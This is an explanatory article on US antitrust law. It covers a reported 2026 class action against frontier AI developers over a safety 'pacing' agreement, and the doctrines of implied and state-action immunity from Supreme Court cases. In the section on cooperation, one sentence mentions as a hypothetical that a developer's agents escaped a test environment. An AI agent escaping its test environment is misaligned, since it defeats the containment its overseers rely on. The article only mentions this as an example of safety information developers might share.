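# Antitrust immunity from regulation, and whether frontier AI oversight provides it

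## Antitrust law and agreements between rival AI developers

US antitrust law protects competition between firms. Its central statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, covers nearly every industry, but courts sometimes hold that close government regulation of an industry gives its firms immunity from antitrust suits. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have a practical interest in that immunity because several of their leaders want to cooperate on safety and some of their customers have sued them over it.

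### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay urging the industry to slow the rate at which it improves AI. The essay proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic,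 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

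On 18 September four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers will get less for their money. They ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

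Their objection is narrower than the headlines suggest. They oppose a private agreement, which they describe as a way to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that any one company may slow down for safety's sake, and, as Huamani also reported, they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

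The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, writing that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July 2026, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

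Press coverage of the case mentions no ruling, motion to dismiss or claim of immunity by any defendant, so the case's status in early December 2026 is uncertain. It would be normal for the defendants not to have responded yet, because the federal rules give a defendant that waives formal service 60 days to respond, and the parties to large class actions often agree to a longer period.

### What Section 1 forbids

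The plaintiffs are suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, those words would ban most business contracts, so courts have long interpreted them as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

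A company that slows down on its own has not made an agreement, even if its rivals welcome the decision. The same is true of four companies that slow down in the same month because each has read the same alarming incident report. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required judges to dismiss complaints that allege only parallel behaviour, without facts that make an agreement plausible.

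The *Buist* plaintiffs can point to public statements and need not infer secret talks, but publicly approving an idea may fall short of committing to carry it out. Amodei described coordination between companies as something still to be arranged, partly with government help, which reads more like a proposal than a deal. The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same terms on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court held that distributors who knew of the plan and went along with it had conspired, even without proof that they had spoken to each other. A friendly reply on social media shows that a company knew of the plan. To show that the company also went along with it, the plaintiffs would have to prove that it actually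 slowed down and tie the slowdown to the September exchange. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may help them, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The July statement may also help, because courts treat conduct that would hurt a firm acting alone as a sign that it acted with others.

Once a plaintiff has shown that an agreement exists, the court chooses a test. Under the per se rule, it condemns certain agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering their justification. Under the rule of reason, the ordinary test, it weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the order of proof for this test in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The defendant must then show a benefit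 to competition. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Most of the work in these cases is economic evidence, and plaintiffs often lose at the first step, so the choice of test can decide the outcome.

### Three kinds of cooperation

Sharing incident data carries the least risk. If one developer tells the others how its agents escaped a test environment, they can fix the same weakness without anyone agreeing to sell less. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court confirmed even for prices in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), and the content of the exchange matters a great deal. A technical account of a failure is fairly safe. But if the developer also reveals that its next model will be three months late, rivals learn that they can compete less hard,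 and a court may question the purpose of the exchange.

Common testing standards carry a little more risk. Companies often write technical standards together, and courts usually apply the rule of reason, but a standard can keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with recruits who voted down a rival plastic product, and the Supreme Court let the liability stand. The equivalent in AI would be a test that only the largest developers can afford. The risk also rises if developers promise each other not to release a model that fails the test, since the standard then limits what each of them can sell.

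A coordinated pause, meaning an agreement between developers to slow or stop AI development under stated conditions, carries the most risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. It therefore looks like an output restriction, which the Supreme Court named alongside price fixing in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) as ordinarily illegal per se. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because college sport cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some rules. Developers could argue that safe frontier AI is also a product that nobody can supply without some agreement, but this stretches the precedent, since each developer can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent.

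Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how much the legal risk depends on design. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it to a defined threshold. Felstead sees little legal concern if each developer remains free to decide whether to pause, because there is then no agreement. If the developers sign a formal pact, he thinks they risk per se condemnation. In an intermediate version, each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He considers this more defensible than a pact, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

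For a pause to hold, developers would need commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection, but these are also strong evidence of an agreement and its terms. A looser arrangement is safer in court, but it gives each developer less reason to trust that the others have stopped.

Amodei's plan is milder than a pause. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. This distinction gives the plan limited protection under Section 1, because competitors can violate the law by agreeing to limit something as well as by agreeing to end it. The Justice Department has also treated slower innovation as a harm in its own right. In 1969 it sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development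 and installation of pollution controls, and the companies settled that year without a trial. The case produced no ruling on the merits, so it carries little weight as precedent, but it shows that a theory like the one in *Buist* is not new.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so a court could not hear evidence that it was bad in one profession. Felstead allows that frontier AI might be different in kind, since its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction.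 That distinction seems weaker than he suggests, because dangerous buildings also threaten people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the defense. A developer would do better to argue that the agreement improves competition, for instance because customers buy more AI when they can trust the tests behind it. That argument suits shared testing much better than it suits a pause.

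### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules. The Justice Department can seek an injunction or, for the most serious agreements, bring criminal charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition and covers everything Section 1 covers. State attorneys general can sue for their residents under federal law and can also use their states' antitrust statutes. Private parties can sue if the violation has injured their business or property. A friendly administration can therefore offer developers only partial assurance, because a Justice Department letter saying it will not challenge a safety agreement does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

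Private suits also account for most of the money at stake. The Clayton Act of 1914 gives a successful plaintiff three times its actual loss, plus legal fees. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for all of the damage, including damage to other members' customers. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays more than its share has no right of contribution, meaning it cannot make the other conspirators reimburse it.

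An example with invented numbers shows how these rules combine. Suppose four developers have 20 million subscribers between them, and a jury finds that an unlawful slowdown cost each subscriber $15. The actual loss is $300 million, which the court triples to $900 million. Three of the developers settled before trial for a total of $100 million. The court subtracts the settlements after tripling, so the fourth developer owes $800 million. If that developer had a tenth of the subscribers, its own customers lost $30 million, and it will pay almost 27 times that sum. Defendants can calculate this in advance, so each has a strong reason not to be the last to settle.

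The *Buist* plaintiffs are a long way from such a verdict. They filed six days after the essay, when a slowdown could hardly have cost subscribers much, and a jury would have to estimate the value of improvements that subscribers never received. The injunction is the more immediate threat because a court can grant one to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

Congress has sometimes limited antitrust liability without removing it. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face only actual damages, rather than treble damages, and are guaranteed review under the rule of reason. Joint safety research might qualify. An agreement to pause probably would not, because the Act does not protect most agreements that restrict the members' other research.

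### Four ways out

A developer that wants more than reduced liability needs a rule that exempts its conduct from antitrust law. Four kinds of protection do this, and they have different sources.

An express exemption is antitrust protection written into a statute. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, for example, lets farmers market their crops jointly through cooperatives, but allows the Secretary of Agriculture to step in if a cooperative raises prices unduly. The waiver Amodei wants would have to take this form to stop private suits, since no agency can cancel another person's claim without authority from Congress. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

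Implied immunity is protection from antitrust liability that a court infers from a federal regulatory statute that is silent about antitrust. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of jointly forcing buyers of newly issued shares to accept costly extra terms. The Supreme Court applied a four-factor test and held that the suit could not proceed because it clashed too seriously with the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision of how banks sell such shares.

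State-action immunity protects conduct that a US state has adopted as its own policy. It dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about a California programme that kept much of the raisin crop off the open market to hold up the price. The growers would plainly have violated antitrust law if they had arranged this among themselves, but the Supreme Court upheld the programme because the state had commanded it. Private companies are protected only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do.

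The fourth kind, the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, protects people who jointly petition government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not reach a joint effort to obtain legislation, even when the motive is to damage a competitor. Developers can therefore lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and the July statement, so far as it asked for government action, probably cannot be a basis for liability. It may still be used as evidence, because in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) the Court allowed trial judges to admit proof of lobbying where it sheds light on the purpose of other conduct. The *Buist* plaintiffs use the request for a waiver in much this way, to argue that the companies knew their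 coordination was legally risky.

The protection covers only the request for government action. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They got the legislation they wanted, but the Supreme Court still held the boycott illegal per se because the lawyers had used a restraint of trade to obtain the law. Developers who jointly stopped training models until Congress passed a safety statute would be in a similar position.

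If a statute required developers to stop at a certain capability threshold, Felstead notes, compliance would not be a conspiracy among competitors. The companies would need no immunity because there would be no agreement to excuse. The plaintiffs in *Buist* have tried to rule out both this route and the first of the four by pleading, according to Stan, that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has compelled the conduct.

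An immunity also takes effect earlier than a defence on the merits. A defendant can usually raise it in a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether antitrust law applies to them. In *Credit Suisse* the trial judge dismissed the case at that stage, so the banks never had to prove that their terms were good for investors. A rule-of-reason case usually depends on economic evidence. Even a developer that wins because the plaintiffs cannot prove a substantial harm to competition will often have to hand over internal documents, pay economists and fight over whether the class can proceed first. That may take years, and the developer risks treble damages throughout. Felstead thinks this prospect deters safety cooperation whether or not the developers would win. A company's lawyers would therefore value even an uncertain immunity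 if a judge could rule on it early.

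## How courts came to infer antitrust immunity from federal regulation

Some regulatory statutes specify whether antitrust law applies. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 expressly exempts associations of exporters, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 provides that antitrust law still applies. Many statutes do neither, and a defendant who claims implied immunity under one of them must persuade a judge that Congress displaced antitrust law without saying so. Lawyers call the result an implied repeal, although the antitrust statutes stay in force and stop applying only to the conduct in question. The Supreme Court worked out when this happens in one case about a bank merger and four about securities markets. A judge deciding whether regulation shields AI developers from antitrust law would start with those cases.

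### A presumption against immunity

The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area agreed to merge, and the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, approved the merger. The Bank Merger Act of 1960 required him to consider the effect on competition first. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger, and the banks argued in the trial court that the Comptroller's approval protected them. They dropped this argument on appeal, but the Supreme Court addressed it anyway because it concerned the division of work between courts and agencies.

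Many people had expected the 1960 Act to give the agency the last word. The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, recalled in 1966 that this had been the general understanding, and it quoted a Senate committee to the same effect. But the Court held that judges strongly disfavour implied repeal and had found it only in cases of "plain repugnancy between the antitrust and regulatory provisions". Repugnancy here means a contradiction between two laws that prevents a court from giving full effect to both.

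The U.S. Supreme Court found no such contradiction in the regulation of bank mergers. The Comptroller had to consider competition but could give it as little weight as he liked. He did not have to hold a hearing, and held none, and the 1960 Act did not specifically provide for judicial review of his decision. The banking agencies had no power to enforce antitrust law against mergers or to grant exemptions from it. In *Pan American World Airways v. United States*, decided earlier the same year, the Court had held that the Sherman Act gave way to an aviation regulator that had both powers. Banking regulators watched closely for insolvency, but they controlled interest rates only in part and let banks lend wherever they pleased. Both committee reports on the Act stated that it would not affect antitrust law.

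This was a demanding rule. The banks had no immunity even though a federal official had examined the transaction at issue, taken competition into account and approved it.

### An exchange's power over outsiders

A few weeks before the bank decision, the Court had faced the same problem in the stock market. Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. He relied on private telephone lines to member firms for current prices on securities traded off the exchange. The exchange's rules required its approval for these lines, which it gave temporarily in the summer of 1958. The following February, without notifying Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to find out why, but officials repeatedly told him that the exchange did not disclose its reasons. According to Silver, one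 of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank badly.

An agreement among competitors to cut a rival off from something it needs is called a group boycott, and at that time it was ordinarily illegal per se. In its defence, the exchange cited the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, under which stock exchanges police their own members and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the exchanges. The federal appeals court in New York accepted the defence, reasoning that antitrust law could not punish the exchange for disciplining its members when the Act obliged it to do so.

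In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that judges should try to give effect to both statutes and infer a repeal only where the 1934 Act could not function without one, and then only to the "minimum extent necessary". The deciding fact was that the SEC could order the exchange to change its rules but could not review how the exchange applied a rule in a particular case. No agency could therefore check whether the exchange had cut off Silver to protect investors or to hurt a competitor. An antitrust court could, without contradicting the SEC, which had no power to decide the question.

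The ruling still left exchanges some protection. The Court accepted that the rule on private lines served the purposes of the 1934 Act, since an unreliable outside dealer could harm members' customers and damage public confidence. An exchange could therefore defend a restraint by showing that it served those purposes. This exchange could not use that defense because it had refused to give Silver an explanation or a hearing. The Court also admitted that its ruling left exchanges without guidance, because without SEC review an exchange would learn that it had gone too far only from an antitrust judgment.

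In dissent, Justice Stewart objected that a proven swindler could now collect treble damages from an exchange merely because it had cut him off without a hearing. He would have protected anything an exchange did in good faith to carry out its duty to regulate itself. The majority did not go that far, but it noted that "a different case" would arise if the SEC could review the particular decision and a court could then review the SEC's ruling.

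### Fixed commissions under SEC review

That different case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975). Members of the exchange had fixed their minimum commissions since 1792, when its founders agreed not to trade public stock for anyone for less than a quarter of one per cent. In 1971 Richard Gordon sued on behalf of small investors, challenging the fixed commissions on orders below $500,000 and seeking $1.5 billion in treble damages. In an unregulated industry he would have had an easy case, because the Court had treated price fixing as illegal per se since 1927.

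The 1934 Act, however, gave the SEC express power over this subject. If an exchange refused to change its rules, the SEC could change them itself on a list of matters that included "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission". The Court spent much of its opinion on the SEC's use of this power. In the early years the agency did little, and it let several increases take effect without comment. Then it became more active:

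- In 1958 it began a study of commissions that led the exchange to reduce some of them.
- In 1963 it published a six-volume report on the securities markets that criticised the structure of commissions.
- In 1968 it pressed the exchanges into discounts for large orders.
- In 1971 it opened the portion of an order above $500,000 to competition, and the next year it lowered the threshold to $300,000.
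- On 1 May 1975 it abolished fixed commissions for public customers altogether.

Eight weeks after the abolition, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the old system of fixed commissions was immune. The Court reasoned that an antitrust court would look only at competition, while the SEC also had to consider the economic health of investors, exchanges and the securities industry. If judges around the country could condemn fixed commissions as illegal per se, the SEC could no longer use the power Congress had given it to decide which commissions were reasonable.

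The conflict was plain for past commissions, since the SEC had permitted what antitrust law would have prohibited. Gordon's request for an injunction was harder to reject, because the SEC had banned most fixed commissions by June 1975 and an injunction would have forbidden much the same thing. The Court still found a conflict. Congress had just passed a statute that confirmed the ban but let the SEC bring fixed commissions back if it made certain findings, and an injunction would have taken that choice away. An agency's power to reverse a ban could therefore support immunity even while the ban was in force.

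The exchange also did not need a formal SEC order telling it to fix commissions, because the Court treated the SEC's long scrutiny and approval as equivalent to one. The Court made immunity a question of law, which makes early dismissal possible. A judge had only to decide whether a lawsuit would interfere with the SEC's authority over commissions, and did not have to hear evidence on whether stock markets needed them to be fixed.

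The SEC and the Justice Department took opposite sides in the case. The Justice Department argued that only pervasive regulation, of the kind that governs public utilities, could displace antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the exchanges relied on one specific SEC power and how the agency had used it, rather than on the breadth of securities regulation.

Three justices who joined the opinion wanted to prevent a looser reading of it. Justice Douglas wrote that the SEC's power of review could justify immunity only if the SEC was using it "actively and aggressively". In his view, antitrust law protects the public's interest in competition, so a court should set it aside only when something equivalent protects that interest. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Brennan, stressed that Congress had known about fixed commissions in 1934 and had chosen to put them under SEC supervision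 instead of banning them.

### When a regulator has made no rules

Douglas's condition became important in *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), which the Court decided on the same day by five votes to four. The case concerned the resale of mutual fund shares. A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy securities and must buy back its shares on demand at roughly the value of the assets behind them. To replace the money it pays out, the fund continuously sells new shares through dealers at a published price, which usually includes a sales charge.

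Before 1940, "bootleg" dealers outside this network exploited the gap between the two prices by buying shares from departing investors for slightly more than the fund would pay and reselling them for slightly less than the published price. Some funds responded with restrictive contracts. The Justice Department sued several funds, their distributors and dealers, and the industry's self-regulatory association, the NASD, over similar contracts. These contracts allegedly required brokers to charge the published price even when they were only matching a seller with a buyer, and barred dealers from trading the shares with each other. Such agreements would ordinarily have been illegal per se.

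The defendants first argued that Congress had compelled the practice, because the Investment Company Act of 1940 required dealers to sell at the published price. The Court read that requirement narrowly, citing the presumption against implied repeal, and held that it did not cover brokers who acted only as agents. But another provision of the Act let a fund restrict the transfer of its shares if it disclosed the restriction in its registration statement and the restriction did not break any SEC rule. In 35 years the SEC had made no rule on the subject, and the Justice Department argued that the agency's unused power could not conflict with antitrust law.

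The U.S. Supreme Court said this argument rested on a misunderstanding of the statute. An early draft had raised doubts about whether funds' existing restrictions would be valid unless the SEC specifically disapproved them. Congress then enacted a version that let the funds act first and left the SEC free to object. Under that version, the SEC could supervise the industry by leaving acceptable practices alone. The Court also had evidence that the SEC knew about the contracts, because the agency had discussed them in its decisions and reports for years without suggesting that they were unlawful. The Court concluded that the SEC's acceptance of the contracts for three decades "manifests an informed administrative judgment".

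That reasoning suits a statute that permits a practice until the agency objects, but it would be risky as a general rule. An agency may have made no rules about a practice because it examined and accepted it, or because it never examined it at all. In this case, the SEC's reports showed that it had been paying attention, and in 1974 it had asked the NASD to change its rules so that brokers could match buyers and sellers at competitive prices.

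The remaining claim was that the NASD and its members had conspired to stop a resale market from developing. The 1940 Act did not authorise that conduct, so the defendants could not rely on the SEC's tolerance of funds' restrictions. The Court gave them immunity because the SEC's regulation was pervasive, a ground it had not needed in *Gordon*. The SEC had to approve changes to the NASD's rules, could order new ones, and had repeatedly weighed competition when it did so. An antitrust suit over activities so close to the SEC's work would expose the defendants to "duplicative and inconsistent standards".

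Justice White, joined by Justice Douglas, argued in dissent that this reversed the presumption. Under the majority's approach, he wrote, immunity became the rule wherever an agency could approve conduct, whether or not the agency had to consider competition. He cited *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (1959), in which the Justice Department could challenge an exchange of television stations under antitrust law even though the Federal Communications Commission had approved it as in the public interest.

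### Share offerings and the four factors

The Court returned to the subject in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), which arose from the technology boom of the late 1990s. When a company first sells shares to the public, a group of investment banks usually handles the sale together. The banks ask investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, a process known as book building. They then agree on a price with the company, buy all the new shares at a discount and resell them to investors at the agreed price. The banks decide which investors can buy at that price. This right is valuable when investors want more shares than the company is selling, because the price then tends to jump once trading begins.

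In January 2002 a group of 60 investors sued ten leading investment banks over several hundred technology offerings. They alleged that the banks had agreed with each other to sell popular new shares only to customers who accepted extra conditions, which took three forms:

- **Laddering.** The customer promised to buy more of the same shares later at rising prices. To use invented numbers, a customer who wanted 1,000 shares at $20 might have had to promise to buy 500 more at $30 and another 500 at $40 once trading began. Promises like these push the price up and make demand look stronger than it is.
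- **Tying.** The customer also had to buy other, less attractive securities from the banks.
- **Excessive commissions.** The customer paid unusually high commissions on later purchases, for example by buying shares in a follow-up offering on which the banks earned fees.

The trial judge dismissed the case, and the appeals court reinstated it. From *Gordon* and the NASD decision, the U.S. Supreme Court drew four factors that it called critical to a finding of immunity:

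1. **Authority.** Securities law gives a regulator the power "to supervise the activities in question".
2. **Use.** There is evidence that the regulator exercises that power.
3. **Conflict.** As a result, applying both securities law and antitrust law would risk "conflicting guidance, requirements, duties, privileges, or standards of conduct".
4. **Core area.** The practices affected by the possible conflict lie "squarely within an area of financial market activity" that securities law seeks to regulate.

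At the end of its opinion, the Court restated the factors more strictly, requiring "clear and adequate" regulatory authority, "active and ongoing" regulation, and a "serious" conflict. Together, these factors determine whether the two bodies of law are "clearly incompatible", the Court's new phrasing of the old repugnancy question.

The Court easily found three of the factors met, leaving only conflict seriously in dispute. Joint marketing of new shares is central to the way companies raise capital, so the conduct lay in the core area. The SEC could forbid, permit or limit virtually every practice involved, including what banks said to investors while gauging demand. It had used that authority to write detailed rules on those conversations and bring cases against banks that broke them. Private investors had also won damages under securities law for nearly identical conduct.

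### Why immunity covered conduct that the SEC prohibited

The investors argued that securities law and antitrust law did not conflict. The SEC itself had disapproved of the practices they complained about, and antitrust law would also condemn them, so a bank could obey both laws by avoiding those practices. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the SEC had disapproved of the practices and assumed that it would continue to do so. It still found a serious conflict, because it expected antitrust courts to make mistakes about which conduct was prohibited.

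The SEC's rules made very fine distinctions between permitted and forbidden conduct. Before an offering was complete, a bank could not ask customers what orders they planned to place as soon as trading began, but it could ask how many shares they hoped to hold in three to six months and what they might pay to reach that number. The SEC encouraged such questions. The rules on tying barred a bank from demanding an extra payment in return for new shares, but let it favour a customer who had separately hired it for other services, so long as the customer had not paid too much for them. To apply these rules, a court would have to know when a commission was excessive. It would also have to predict whether the SEC would keep the rules, since *Gordon* had protected the agency's freedom to change them.

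The same evidence could also support either side. Suppose a banker and a customer discuss how long the customer plans to hold the shares. A plaintiff would present the conversation as a demand for laddering, and the bank would present it as a lawful search for long-term investors. Plaintiffs could bring such cases in dozens of courts, where judges and juries without securities expertise might reach different conclusions on similar facts. Even if the lawsuits targeted only prohibited conduct, banks that feared treble damages would then avoid permitted conversations and joint work that the SEC wanted them to continue.

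The Court weighed this harm against the benefit of antitrust enforcement, which it considered unusually small. The SEC already enforced its rules, and injured investors could sue under securities law. Congress had also tightened the requirements for securities lawsuits in 1995 and 1998, and the Court did not want plaintiffs to avoid them by relabelling securities claims as antitrust claims. The SEC also had to consider competition when it made rules. White had complained in 1975 that the majority gave immunity without requiring such a duty. In 2007 the Court counted the duty in favour of immunity, though not as one of the four factors.

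The conflict in *Credit Suisse* was weaker than the one in *Gordon*. In *Gordon*, securities law had permitted conduct that antitrust law would have punished, and the SEC had kept the power to permit it again. Even if the two bodies of law had matched on every point in *Credit Suisse*, the banks would still have been immune, because courts might make mistakes in applying them. The Court acknowledged that every antitrust case carries some risk of error, but it treated the risk in share offerings as exceptional because the SEC's lines between permitted and forbidden conduct were unusually hard to see and the banks had to work together to sell the shares. A regulated industry with clear rules, or one whose firms do not need to cooperate, would have a much weaker claim to immunity on this ground.

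### The rejected compromise and the separate opinions

In the trial court, the SEC had wanted complete immunity for the banks, while the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had wanted none. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, proposed a compromise in which the trial judge would reconsider the case and decide whether the allegations of prohibited conduct could in practice be separated from conduct that the SEC allowed. The suit could proceed only if the two were not "inextricably intertwined". The Solicitor General worried that a broader immunity might protect banks even if they openly divided markets among themselves.

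The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the proposal because it would still require non-expert judges to draw the same line from the same ambiguous evidence. But the Court said that an agreement to divide markets seemed to fall well outside the core of share offerings, and it expressed no view on whether such an agreement would be immune.

Justice Stevens agreed that the banks should win, but he saw no need for immunity. He would have treated their agreements as joint ventures that help competition, because banks that sell shares together raise more capital and spread risks that none of them would want to bear alone. He also thought it frivolous to claim that one group of banks could restrain trade in a market as large as the securities market. If the banks had taken advantage of anyone, he thought, it was the companies that hired them, which might have a claim for breach of duty. His approach would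 have ended this case just as early but kept antitrust law in force for later cases.

Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, rejected the premise that the securities statutes were silent about antitrust. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 each contain a savings clause, a provision that leaves other law in force. Both clauses preserve "any and all" other rights and remedies. The Sherman Act had been law for more than forty years when Congress wrote the clauses, so he concluded that they preserved antitrust suits. He also rejected the argument that they saved only state-law remedies, because Congress had named the states elsewhere in the same statutes when it meant to refer to them.

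The majority answered that the government had made the same argument in *Gordon*, and that the Court must have rejected it there to find immunity. Thomas's reading of the text is more natural, but the majority's view is the law. A regulatory statute that preserves other remedies only in general terms may therefore not preserve antitrust suits. Congress can remove the doubt by naming the antitrust laws, as it did in the Telecommunications Act.

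Lower courts have since extended *Credit Suisse* to other securities practices and refused immunity in several other regulated industries. The table below applies the four factors from *Credit Suisse* to all four securities cases, although the Court did not formulate them until the fourth.

| Case | Authority over the conduct | Use of that authority | Conflict with antitrust law | Core area of regulation | Result |
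|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silver* (1963) | No: the SEC could change exchange rules but could not review how an exchange applied them | None possible | None: the SEC had no decision that a court could contradict | Probably: the rule on private lines served self-regulation | No immunity |
| *Gordon* (1975) | Yes: express power over commissions | Yes: close review from 1958, ending in abolition | Yes: the SEC had allowed fixed commissions and could allow them again | Yes | Immunity |
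| *NASD* (1975) | Yes: power to override funds' restrictions and change NASD rules | Yes, though disputed: no rules on funds' restrictions, but three decades of informed acceptance | Yes: the SEC could permit what antitrust law made illegal per se | Yes | Immunity |
| *Credit Suisse* (2007) | Yes: power over virtually every aspect of share offerings | Yes: detailed rules and enforcement | Yes: mistakes by courts would deter conduct that the SEC encouraged | Yes | Immunity |

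## Immunity for conduct that a state directs and supervises

Implied immunity depends on which of two federal statutes Congress wanted to prevail, while state-action immunity involves a federal statute and a state's policy. Under the Constitution, federal law normally overrides conflicting state law, so the immunity exists only because the Supreme Court has read the Sherman Act as not applying to the states. Because states are governments in their own right, the Court was unwilling to assume that Congress had silently forbidden them to restrict competition. A defendant therefore has to show that the restriction was really the state's decision. It does not have to show that an antitrust suit would disrupt a regulator's work, which was the main dispute in *Credit Suisse*.

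### California's raisin programme

In 1940 one district of California produced almost all the raisins that Americans ate and nearly half of the world's crop. A state statute, the Agricultural Prorate Act, allowed growers there to keep raisins off the market, but only through a public procedure. Ten growers could petition a state commission made up of California's Director of Agriculture and eight members appointed by the governor. If the commission agreed after a hearing, the director picked a committee, largely from the growers' nominees, to draft a marketing programme. The commission then held a second hearing and could change the draft. Finally, 65 per cent of the growers, owning at least 51 per cent of the acreage, had to consent. Once the programme was in force, selling outside it was a crime.

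The 1940 programme let a grower sell only 30 per cent of his standard raisins through ordinary channels. Half the crop went into a pool that the committee sold in a way meant to keep the market stable, and at least a fifth went into a surplus pool, mostly for by-products. Growers' prices rose at once from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Brown, a grower and packer who had already contracted to deliver 762½ tons, sued to stop state officials from enforcing the programme against him.

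In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that California's programme would have violated the Sherman Act if growers had arranged it by private agreement. It also assumed that Congress could have banned the state's programme, but found no sign in the Act's text or history that Congress had meant to do so. The Act applies to "persons" and never mentions states as lawmakers, and its sponsor had told the Senate that it prevented only "business combinations". The growers' vote did not turn the programme into a private agreement, because the vote was one of the conditions that California had attached to its own rule.

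The opinion also set a limit that has shaped later cases. A state cannot create immunity by authorising private parties to violate the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful. California had done more, since its commission adopted the programme and the state enforced it with criminal penalties.

### Why federal approval does not count

In *Parker*, the Justice Department argued that California's programme violated the Sherman Act, even though the Department of Agriculture had supported the programme through a federal loan agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the loans when it held that the programme was compatible with a federal statute on farm marketing and did not unlawfully burden trade between states. But the loans played no part in its Sherman Act ruling, which depended on the fact that California had commanded the restraint.

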